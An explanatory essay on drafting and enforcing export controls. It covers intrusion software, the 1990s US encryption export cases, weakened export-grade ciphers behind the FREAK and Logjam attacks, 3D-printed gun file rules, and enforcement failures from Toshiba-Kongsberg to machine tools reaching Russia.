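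The drafter then applies the text to each activity and notes the exact words that leave it uncontrolled or exempt it. Assurances in a preamble or a press release do not count. If an activity could go ahead only because officials would probably approve it, the draft has failed for that activity. The drafter also checks any narrower draft against a second list, of the abuses that prompted the control, to see whether it still covers them.

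The table shows how this test applies to five activities, assuming that the testing tool has no encryption features and that the researchers do not plan to publish.

| Activity | 2013 Wassenaar text | 2015 US draft | US rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a spyware sample to an antivirus company | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Privately explaining to a foreign software maker how to exploit a flaw in its product, so that it can fix it | Controlled on a plain reading | Licence needed on a plain reading | Exempt as disclosure |
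| Sending a commercial testing tool to an American company's office in Brazil | Controlled | Licence needed; favourable review | No licence needed, under ACE |
| Teaching an unpublished exploit method to a private researcher in China who is not fixing a flaw | Controlled | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Selling a spyware console to a foreign security agency that will use it covertly | Controlled | Licence needed | Licence needed |

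The Chinese researcher may be harmless, but BIS could reasonably decide to review such a transfer. Under the test, the drafter must at least make that decision openly. In a similar case from BIS's published answers, an American company trains a partner's security staff in a country such as China, and a few local officials attend. The company could train the staff under ACE, but it needs a licence to release controlled items while the officials are present.

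Consent works better as a condition on an exception, where BIS put it, than as part of the definition, because an exporter using the exception has to consider what a particular buyer will do. Limiting the definition to software meant for use without the owner's permission, a change suggested by the table, would remove every genuine testing tool from the controls. But it would also remove any spyware whose maker called it a testing tool, since the code can be the same.

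Each redraft needs to be checked against both lists again, because exemptions create errors of their own. In May 2022 BIS found that an exporter could avoid the consent condition by adding encryption to a hacking tool, which moved the tool to a different entry with a different licence exception. BIS added the same condition to that exception. It also found that its 2021 text had accidentally let exporters send any of the listed hacking tools to police in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, when BIS had meant to allow only digital evidence for investigations.

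## Deciding what to do about published code and teaching: cryptography

The 2013 controls on hacking tools exempted software that anyone could download, but earlier US controls on encryption did not. Until January 2000 an American generally needed a licence to post an encryption program on the internet, even a short one written to illustrate an idea. Phil Karn, an engineer, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each challenged the rule in court, though their cases resolved less than people often suppose.

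Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra binary digit (bit) doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Banks and hospitals need this protection as much as armies do. The U.S. government worried that foreign intelligence targets would use it too. A State Department official, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), gave ships, submarines, terrorists and drug smugglers as examples.

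### From cipher machines to code, sockets and advice

The State Department originally controlled almost all encryption as a munition. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls*, the department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys, and let them export some stronger products to banks and American-owned subsidiaries.

Source code came under the control because a program called a compiler can easily turn it into object code, the form a computer runs. If the licence requirement had covered only finished products, a company could have avoided it by sending the source code abroad for the customer to compile.

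In Bernstein's case, the State Department applied this reasoning even to text in English. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and in 1992 he asked the department whether he needed a licence to publish it. He had described it in an academic paper and in two programs totalling fewer than four printed pages, and he later wrote out the programs as instructions in English. The department replied that all three were munitions. In June 1995, after he sued, it released the paper but continued to restrict the programs and the instructions.

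Snuffle could not encrypt anything until a user supplied a one-way hash function and compiled the result. These functions, which the government did not control, reduce a message to a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the message. Bernstein thought it absurd to control encryption but not hash functions, because it was easy to build encryption from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to prove the point.

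The controls also covered interfaces built to accept encryption. Suppose an American company sells a mail program that doesn't encrypt anything itself but has an interface where customers can add an encryption module without the company's help. A buyer in Brazil adds a Brazilian module and has a secure mail program, although no encryption has left the United States. Officials wanted to prevent this, but interfaces for add-ons are a normal part of software design, and a company that removes one to avoid licensing also loses its harmless uses. A summary table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC* still puts an "open cryptographic interface" in a separate class. Under this exception, the main one for encryption, a company can send such an item to customers in a list of favoured countries but not to a private firm elsewhere, although it can send that firm encryption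 source code.

Finally, from December 1996 an American needed a licence to give foreigners technical assistance, including training, with the intent to help them develop encryption abroad that would have needed a licence if it were American. An engineer who flew to Helsinki to fix a Finnish company's encryption program could break the rule without bringing any American code. The drafters added that "mere teaching or discussion of information about cryptography" did not establish the forbidden intent. That helped lecturers, but a teacher whose students went on to write encryption software abroad still depended on an official's view of the teacher's intent.

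### The book and the disk

Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains printed source code. The department told him the book was free to export. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

Karn sued in Washington and lost. The district court accepted that the government was restricting the disk because of what a computer could do with it, not to suppress the ideas on it. It therefore applied a fairly lenient test, under which a rule must serve an important interest and restrict speech no more than necessary. Karn argued that the algorithms were already available abroad or were so weak that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, could break them. The court treated this as a disagreement about foreign policy and declined to examine it.

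After the Commerce Department took over encryption controls, it also refused him a licence. The district court then ordered a hearing on the factual question of whether the disk and the printed code differed in any way that mattered for producing a working encryption system, but the case ended without an answer.

### The move to the Commerce Department

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), now BIS, issued its rules on 30 December. Under the ordinary dual-use system, encryption should have gained several protections that munitions lack. The published exclusion covers software open to the public. Officials normally have to consider whether foreigners can buy the same thing elsewhere, and the system exempts university research, teaching,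 and foreign products with only a little American content.

The president's order and the new rules withheld all of these from encryption software. The order's justification was that officials were controlling the software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey. BXA also defined posting encryption software on a website as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. The White House warned that encryption products would go back on the munitions list if the new rules did not control encryption adequately.

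A printed book of source code remained free of export controls, though BXA reserved the right to control print that a computer could easily scan. The exemptions for research and teaching also appeared to apply to encryption technology, so a professor could explain a cipher in a paper, though posting the program required a licence.

The transfer did loosen controls on commercial products. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years, meaning that someone other than the user could obtain a spare key, which would let police read messages. The new rules also covered some software that had little to do with secrets. Bernstein records in *Details of the regulations* that BXA kept virus-protection software on its list until January 1998.

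### Bernstein's rulings

Judge Marilyn Patel heard Bernstein's case in San Francisco. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss it, holding that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she ruled that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Bernstein then challenged the new Commerce Department rules, and Patel struck those down too on 25 August 1997.

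*Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in 1997, relied on three safeguards that the Supreme Court had required for film censorship in 1965. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, the speaker must have prompt access to a court, and the censor must go to court and justify any ban. The Bureau of Export Administration's licensing process provided none of these. The bureau had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. A refused applicant could appeal only within the department. Under the rules, officials had only to consider national security and foreign policy interests, a standard vague enough to let them refuse anyone.

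Patel sharply criticized the exception for printed code. Government lawyers admitted that someone could turn printed code into a working program, but said that this took skill. She replied that the rule would then stop only "the more inept", while the foreigners who posed the greater threat would make the effort to convert it. She also noted that *Science*, like many journals, was published both on paper and online. Because the legal questions were new, she limited her order to Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program.

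On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test. The government mainly argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. Fletcher answered that people read source code and that computers cannot run it until someone compiles it. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this could not give officials the power to license speech.

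The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought source code was mainly a tool. Most people who use encryption code want to protect their messages and have no interest in discussing mathematics, so in his view the rules regulated conduct. He would have let Bernstein argue that they were unconstitutional as applied to him, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

The panel's opinion never became settled law, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. BXA changed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel. Bernstein still found the new rules too burdensome. EFF's *Bernstein v. US Dept. of Justice Case Archive* records that he renewed his challenge in January 2002. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ruled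 against him in July 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue.

### Junger, and what the courts left open

Junger taught a computer law course at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website, and the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* reports that he also worried whether he could admit foreign students to his class. The Commerce Department told him he needed licences for the programs but could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code. In 1998 a district court found source code "inherently functional" and rejected his challenge.

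In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling, unlike the Ninth Circuit's, still stands. The judges did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the new regulations. They said that what code can do matters to how strong a reason the government has for regulating it, and that the government would have to show real harms that the rule would reduce.

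| Case | Was source code protected speech? | Did the controls fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Karn, 1996 | The court applied a speech test without treating the disk as specially protected | No |
| Bernstein, 1996–97 | Yes | Yes, but the order was narrow |
| Bernstein appeal, 1999 | Yes, as cryptographers use it | Yes, in an opinion the court later withdrew |
| Junger appeal, 2000 | Yes | Undecided |

No court in these cases weighed evidence of harm to intelligence against the loss of speech. The Ninth Circuit panel expressly gave no view on object code, the form in which most people receive software. The courts also never decided whether the government may require a license to give advice. Patel held the rule on technical assistance unenforceable only because it depended on definitions she had already struck down.

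A government can sometimes restrict code even when it counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs had some First Amendment protection, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. Patel's objections were also largely procedural. A licensing rule with a firm deadline, a specific standard and prompt review by a judge would have been much harder to attack.

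### The January 2000 exception and today's notice duty

On 14 January 2000 BXA created an exception for publicly available encryption source code. BXA said in the Federal Register (2000) that it did this partly to take account of the "open source" approach, in which programmers publish code for others to use and improve. An author could post the code without waiting for permission, but had to tell the government where it was. The next month, Commerce reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his own code. An October notice in the Federal Register (2000) extended the exception to object code distributed free of charge, which let people post programs that ordinary users could run.

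In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security still required notice of all public encryption source code by the time of export. A March 2021 rule, the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), narrowed this requirement to "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted.

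Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, an author who publishes such code must email its web address, or a copy, to BIS and to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator. An author who gave an address must send the new one if the code moves, but need not report changes to the code. An author who sent a copy must send a new one whenever the encryption functions change. Once the author has sent any required notice, public source code is outside the regulations, even if the author charges a royalty on products made from it. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* interprets the rules the same way for open-source projects. Publicly available compiled programs are also outside the regulations if their source code qualifies.

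| Same encryption program | Early 1997 | Late 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code printed in a book | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Source code on a public website | Licence needed | No licence, but notice | Notice only for non-standard cryptography |
| Free compiled program on a public website | Licence needed | No licence, if its source code qualified | Outside the rules, if its source code qualifies |

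Requiring authors to notify the government of published code gives it much of what it can realistically get from controlling that code. Officials learn that a new method exists and can study it, and the author doesn't have to wait for them. A notice requirement doesn't keep the code from foreigners, so a government that thinks secrecy is essential would gain little from it. However, the licensing system had not kept determined foreigners from the code either.

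### Why the government loosened the controls

The sequence of changes suggests primarily commercial motives, because at each stage the main beneficiaries were customers whom American companies wanted to serve. In 1997 the Commerce Department eased export controls for banking. The following year it stopped requiring a key-recovery promise for 56-bit products, and extended favourable treatment to insurers, health organisations, online merchants and the subsidiaries of American companies. In September 1999 the administration announced that, after a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to non-government users everywhere except seven countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism.

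Companies also had support in Congress. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act would have removed most licensing of commercial encryption, and 258 of the 435 House members eventually sponsored it. The administration opposed the bill, and two House committees produced much more restrictive versions, so it might not have passed. But its support in the House gave the administration good reason to make its own changes first.

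The courts are a poor explanation for the changes to commercial products. Those changes began before any appeals court had ruled, and they mostly concerned compiled software, which the Bernstein panel's ruling did not cover. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the litigation helped bring about the exception for public source code. BXA widened its treatment of source code between its draft of late 1999 and the final rule, while the rehearing was pending, and the new rule ended the government's risk of losing before a larger panel. BXA attributed the change to open-source development, and the Congressional Research Service reports that companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticized the draft.

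The availability of strong encryption abroad was a constant complaint, but it explains the timing of the policy change less well. Such encryption was already available abroad in 1996, when Clinton's order stated that exports could do harm even if comparable products were available elsewhere. Foreign competition strengthened the argument about lost sales, but it had not been enough by itself to change the policy.

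There is little public evidence that intelligence needs changed. In 1998 the administration announced plans for an FBI-run technical centre to help police deal with encryption, which suggests officials were trying to cope with encryption they could no longer keep from spreading. But the centre was meant for police work, and the NSA's own assessment is not public.

### The case that the delay was worth having

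The government's best argument is that the controls, by keeping strong encryption out of ordinary American products for several years, could have preserved access to a large share of the world's traffic while intelligence agencies developed other methods. Most people never choose an encryption program. They use whatever comes with their computer or telephone, and if that is weak or missing, their messages remain readable even though a better program is free to download. Agencies gain a great deal from such careless targets, including careless members of well-organised groups.

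On this view, the availability of encryption abroad is a weaker objection than it looks. A specialist program on a Finnish website hinders surveillance far less than strong encryption switched on in every copy of a popular American browser. Patel's remark about "the more inept" is also somewhat less persuasive, because inept targets were the ones such a policy could realistically catch.

The argument works much better for mass-market products than for published research. A careless smuggler would not have added a hash function to Snuffle and compiled it in order to arrange a shipment. The government could correctly answer that companies would build public source code into products, but it could have controlled the export of those products. Foreign companies could also have used the code, but many already had access to strong methods, and a printed book would have given them the code anyway.

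Whether the delay was justified depends on what the agencies read and what they did with it, which remains secret. The harms are easier to identify. Bernstein spent years in correspondence and litigation over four pages of code. The Ninth Circuit panel cited evidence that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming later licence applications. Another harm became clear only in 2015.

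### What the weakened ciphers cost later

Web browsers and servers protect their connections with a protocol now called TLS. In the 1990s its designers included deliberately weak "export" options, with 512-bit public keys, so that American companies could sell the software abroad. Public keys have a mathematical structure that attackers can exploit, so they must be much longer than the 40-bit and 56-bit keys that encrypt the messages. Companies no longer needed the weak options after 2000, but many servers still accepted them fifteen years later.

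*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche and colleagues, 2015) described an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server changes the browser's opening message to request export encryption, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it asked for stronger encryption, but errors in several widely used programs made them accept it. The attacker then factors a 512-bit number to get the private key, and can read or alter the connection. By 2015, the factoring took hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused one weak key for long periods, so an attacker could spread that cost over many victims.

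When the researchers announced the flaw on 3 March 2015, 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted the export option, according to scans by a University of Michigan team. The figure for all servers offering secure web connections was 26.3 per cent.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described a related attack called Logjam. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method that two computers use to agree on a secret key over an open line. The flaw was in the protocol, so even a correctly written browser could be vulnerable. The researchers found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites with secure connections accepted export-strength Diffie-Hellman. After about a week of preparatory computing for one 512-bit prime number, they could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. Because 82 per cent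 of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, that week of computing exposed about 7 per cent of the popular sites.

These figures measure exposure, and neither study counted how many people had lost data. The export rules were not the only cause, since programmers made the errors behind FREAK and server operators left obsolete options switched on. But neither attack would have worked in this form if export law had not given companies a reason to build weak options into a worldwide standard. Americans were vulnerable too, because they used the same servers. An expiry clause would not have helped, because the code companies had already installed would have remained after the legal duty ended. A drafter considering whether to permit a weakened version of a tool should therefore require a way to switch it off later, or withhold the tool altogether.

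### Gun files and a narrower exception

The eCFR text of August 2026 has one other exception to the exclusion for published material, which covers files for making firearms. *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) added it when the bureau took over export controls on many firearms from the State Department. A court order kept the files under the stricter munitions rules until 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). The bureau loosened other firearm export controls in September 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but the exception for files remains.

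The exception applies only if someone posts a file on the internet that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. The machine must also be able to use the file to produce a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. The exception does not cover a history of the rifle, a printed drawing or an online lecture on gunsmithing.

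Similar wording would have changed the encryption cases. If the 1996 rule had covered only posted programs that were ready to run and encrypt messages, Bernstein could have published Snuffle, which was incomplete. Karn could have exported his disk, because the source code on it still needed compiling, and Junger could have posted his source code. An interface for plugging in somebody else's encryption would also have been exempt. The rule would still have covered a free, working program on a public website, which is close to what the government said it feared.

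But narrow wording is easy to get around. A gun designer can post a file that needs one more conversion before a printer can use it, and free software may do the conversion in minutes. The reference to internet posting may leave another gap. After taking its gun files off its website, the Texas company Defense Distributed mailed them to customers on USB drives for part of 2018. On a plain reading, the exception does not cover files distributed that way. The drafters accepted less control so that the rule would leave most discussion of firearms alone. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many people one extra step would stop.

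New Jersey's 2018 law is worded more broadly. It makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or a component. Defense Distributed challenged the law as a restriction on speech, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company. Krause's opinion, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), holds that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Someone who claims its protection has to show how people use the particular code to communicate. Relevant facts include whether it is source or object code, who is communicating with whom, and what the code expresses. The company had not explained what its files contained or which of them the law prohibited, so the court rejected its claim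 without deciding whether the files were speech.

Judge Krause rejected the comparison between code and sheet music that the Sixth Circuit had drawn in Junger's case. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use, whereas some code only makes a machine perform a task. Her test would probably still have protected Bernstein, who gave the court extensive evidence that cryptographers use source code to explain and check ideas. The test would be harder to satisfy for files that people rarely read, which may include the weights of a published AI model.

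The Supreme Court may have to choose between these approaches. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and as of early December the justices had not decided whether to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

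## Enforcing the control: what failed and why

A control with sensible limits and exceptions still fails if nobody checks what leaves the country. After a failure, politicians often call for a longer list, so a drafter needs to find out whether the old list already covered the tool that got through. Four failures involving machine tools and the parts they make are well documented: Japanese and Norwegian sales to a Soviet shipyard, British licences for Iraq, the centrifuge business of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Russia's purchases since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In each case, control lists already covered at least some of the goods.

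### Propeller machines for Leningrad

CoCom barred its members from selling machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). In 1980 a Soviet trading organisation sought machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring had alerted Moscow to how accurately the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, according to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989). Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian defence company, supplied the controllers and the propeller software.

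Both companies gave false descriptions when they asked their governments for permission. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) thought it was approving a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Verification failed. No inspector questioned the application, although the declared model was not in Toshiba Machine's sales brochures, and no official noticed that the company shipped a different machine, two storeys high and weighing about 220 tonnes. In 1983 the company sold the Soviets four five-axis machines under another false description.

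In Japan, MITI alone decided on licences, and it had 34 inspectors for the CoCom rules. Norway had six licensing officials. The Christian Science Monitor described the Japanese system as geared to promoting exports, and quoted an official who thought that agencies with competing interests should share licensing decisions. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that a MITI official had shown Toshiba Machine how to get around the rules.

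Japanese and Pentagon officials gave conflicting accounts of how the sale was discovered, but no licensing office found it in either account. Japanese officials said that the Moscow manager of Wako Koeki, the small trading firm that had brought the parties together, demanded money for his silence in December 1985 and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues.

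Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five, and promised to increase its inspectors to 80. According to the National Academies, it also gave MITI, which had previously relied on economic grounds, an explicit power to restrict exports on international security grounds. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and proposed random checks inside exporting firms.

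A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the original sale. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports. Norway proposed extending its own limit from two years to ten.

The damage is hard to measure. King's College London gives alleged costs to the US Navy of $1 billion to $100 billion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports the company's claim that the Soviets already had similar French technology. The political effect was clearer. A campaign to loosen American export controls had been gaining strength in 1987, but Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the Toshiba disclosures set it back. Because the machines were already on the control list, the case strongly supported adding inspectors but gave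 little reason to keep unrelated items under control.

### Machine tools for Iraq

British guidelines from 1984 barred exports that would significantly increase the ability of Iran or Iraq to prolong their war. After the ceasefire of August 1988, junior ministers from three departments agreed to apply the guidelines more loosely, which let previously prohibited machine tools go to Iraq. The ministers told neither Parliament nor Customs, according to MEED, a business magazine covering the Middle East.

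Matrix Churchill, a toolmaker in the English Midlands, had been under Iraqi control since 1987. One of its contracts, placed through a Chilean company, was for machines to make shell fuses, and another was for machines to make rocket launcher parts. HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) records that the government licensed both because the applications stated a civil use.

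Officials failed to compare that stated use with what the government already knew. In December 1988 a defence official told ministers that intelligence sources said the company's lathes were for making shells and munitions, according to a parliamentary motion by Hain (1996), an opposition MP citing the report of an inquiry by the judge Sir Richard Scott. But Ian Lang, the trade secretary, told the Commons that the junior ministers who approved the licences had not seen the intelligence reports that would have shown the military use (Hansard, 1996).

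Both sides quoted Scott selectively. HM Treasury's *Scott Clears Waldegrave of Intent to Mislead* (1996) printed his finding that William Waldegrave, one of the ministers, would not have let the licences through had he known the true state of the intelligence. Robin Cook, speaking for the opposition, quoted Scott's view that the intelligence was "so strong" that claiming the machines might be for civilian use amounted to turning a blind eye. Both findings can be true, because one department may hold a warning that another department's minister never reads.

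Workload probably contributed. In a later debate, also in Hansard (1996), an MP cited Scott's finding that a Ministry of Defence officer saw only seven of 26 export licences for Iraq. Lang replied in defence that officials had dealt with some 76,000 applications in 1988–89. His figure also suggests a risk in long control lists, since each new entry gives the same officials more applications to handle. The British case also weakens the advice given to Japan, because three departments with different interests shared the decisions and the machines were still exported.

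The exports came to light because West German authorities warned Britain in March and May 1990 that Iraq was using the machines for military purposes. Customs charged three directors in February 1991. Because a lathe is not a weapon, the prosecutors argued that the machines, tooling and computer programs, taken together, were specially designed for military purposes. Their alternative argument was that the programs and some of the tooling were. The prosecutors abandoned the trial in November 1992, after the former minister Alan Clark gave evidence. He had accepted that toolmakers might have inferred from a 1988 meeting with him that they did not need to state the true use.

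Scott's 1996 report criticised a law that gave the government "unfettered power" over exports, according to the Quadripartite Committee's *First Report*. The law dated from 1939, and ministers had meant it to be temporary. The *Export Control Act 2002* (2002) replaced it. The new law limited the government's power to impose controls and let Parliament scrutinise them, but it also added powers over arms brokering and technology transferred by intangible means, a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 2002). The government had also changed how intelligence reached the people deciding on licences, and this reform most directly addressed what had gone wrong.

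### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

Khan had taken centrifuge documents from the Netherlands to Pakistan, where he ran the uranium enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), prosecutors did not renew the charges because they could not serve him a summons in Pakistan or obtain the documents he had taken there. He later sold centrifuge parts abroad through many of the channels he had used to import them.

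Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) controlled centrifuge parts and many of the materials for making them. Malaysia was not a member, and a company there called SCOPE made parts for Libya. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that investigators had identified about half a dozen such workshops. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, pointed out that the network could design a component in one country, make it in another and ship it through a third, so no government saw more than a fragment.

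Malaysia's lack of NSG controls only partly explains the failure. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* shows that some of the aluminium tube on a June 2002 invoice to SCOPE was already on nuclear dual-use lists. The invoice does not show whether the seller needed a licence where it operated, or had one. The network also planned a workshop in Libya to make parts it could not buy, and a middleman told Malaysian police that machines for the workshop came from companies in Spain and Italy, both NSG members.

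American and British intelligence services exposed the Malaysian link when they told the government that a ship bound for Libya in October 2003 was carrying parts from a local company, SCOPE. The company admitted making the parts but said it did not know their final destination, Dawn reported. The prime minister ordered an investigation after a briefing that November, according to the Malaysian police.

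Libya gave up its programme. Lin recounts in *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* that Khan confessed in February 2004 and received a presidential pardon. Two months later, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt export controls on goods for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In a study of Khan's network, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that enforcement needed improvement even in states that followed the multilateral rules. Police had arrested many of the network's members and suppliers, but the centrifuge designs and know-how survived.

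### Machine tools for Russia

The European Union has banned exports of computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools to Russia. According to StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, the United States and its partners keep a list of the fifty categories of goods they most want to withhold, and five of these cover CNC lathes and their parts. The European Court of Auditors found in *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) that the EU has largely stopped direct exports of the goods the Russian military needs most, but that circumvention continued.

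China replaced most of the lost supply. Its share of the foreign machine tools reaching Russia rose from 20 per cent before the invasion to 62 per cent by the end of 2022 and 71 per cent in 2024, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures in The Odessa Journal's *Foreign Intelligence Service*. The Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a campaign group, estimates China's share at 80 to 90 per cent of imports in both 2023 and 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector*. The two sources may be counting different things, but China is the dominant supplier in both, and it has not joined the sanctions.

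EU restrictions do not fully cover European manufacturers' subsidiaries in countries such as Turkey, China and India. Russia acquired at least 57 machines, worth over $26.5 million, from these subsidiaries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia acquires European and Chinese machine tools worth $ 18 billion*. C4ADS (2024), an American research organisation, traced used machines through brokers in third countries. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* pictured a 2001 Japanese machine in a Chinese reseller's stock.

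Much of this became public through trade records and leaked company papers. In September 2026 the German newspaper *Die Zeit* used internal documents to show that Priminer, a German-Chinese toolmaker, had kept supplying Russian companies, including some in the defence industry. Many of the machines had Siemens control systems, according to The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026).

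Prosecutors have had some success. On 12 August 2026 an Austrian court convicted two Belarusian cousins whose Vienna company had sent CNC machines to Russia with faked end-user certificates. The director was sentenced to 21 months, 19 of them suspended, and went free because he had already been in custody, according to Reuters' *Austrian court convicts Belarusians over supplying Russian arms industry* (2026). Two months earlier a Belgian court sentenced a man to five years in prison for exporting dual-use goods to Russia, according to European Pravda's *У Бельгії росіянина засудили до 5 років в’язниці* (2026). The offences may have differed too much to compare the sentences, but the EU auditors found that national enforcement varies enough for traders to seek out a lenient member state.

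The EU has responded mainly by naming more buyers and middlemen. In July 2026 it listed companies in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan (Ismailov, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, 2026). Another package that year named almost 1,600 people and entities (EEAS, *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings*). On 25 November the EU tightened trade restrictions on 15 more Russian entities (Council of the EU, *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). It also removed one entity from the list because it had changed its conduct and given "credible assurances" (The Brussels Times, *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*, 2026).

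Controlling nearly all Russian buyers is easier to defend than controlling nearly all buyers of lathes. According to the Kyiv Post, the Economic Security Council analysed 210 Russian machine-tool importers and found that at least 190 had worked with defence firms. Some of those 190 presumably also had civilian customers, but few of the 210 were clearly harmless.

The controls seem to have affected where Russia buys its machines more than whether it can buy them. Ukrainian military intelligence says Western machines became harder to get in 2024 and Russia turned further to China, RBC-Ukraine reported. StateWatch calls the tighter rules a significant setback for Russia's defence industry and says the arms maker Kalashnikov began developing its own machine tools. Both judgements come from Ukrainian bodies with an interest in stronger sanctions.

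### Would a longer list have helped?

| Cause | Examples | Would a wider list have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| False end-use statements | Toshiba Machine, Matrix Churchill, the Vienna company | No. The machines already needed licences |
| A government that looked away | British ministers and officials, on Cook's reading of Scott | No |
| Suppliers outside the regime | SCOPE, Chinese toolmakers | Not directly, but controls on imported parts might |
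| Goods moved after sale | Used machines resold to Russia | Rarely. Most depended on unenforced resale conditions or on sellers outside the rules |
| Skilled people who took knowledge with them | Khan | Very little |

CoCom also had a case of a government ignoring violations. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses of a kind on CoCom's control list. Washington first refused, then changed its mind because a French company was selling similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted to the sales, which it had not submitted for approval. The control therefore stopped only the company that had applied for permission. Wrubel uses the case to show how little CoCom could do about a member that ignored it.

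The best argument for a wider control is that suppliers outside the regime still get machines to Russian arms makers. These include Chinese machines with Siemens and Fanuc controllers, and StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* describes the makers of those controllers as the only remaining point of leverage. Requiring a licence for every controller sold to a Chinese toolmaker would use that leverage, but it would also burden thousands of workshops that have nothing to do with Russia. The NSG dropped most controller hardware from its list in 1996, and a general control would bring it back for a different purpose. A narrower rule could forbid controller makers from supplying or supporting toolmakers that a government has publicly named as suppliers to Russian arms firms. That rule would require good information about a few companies but no change to the list of tools.

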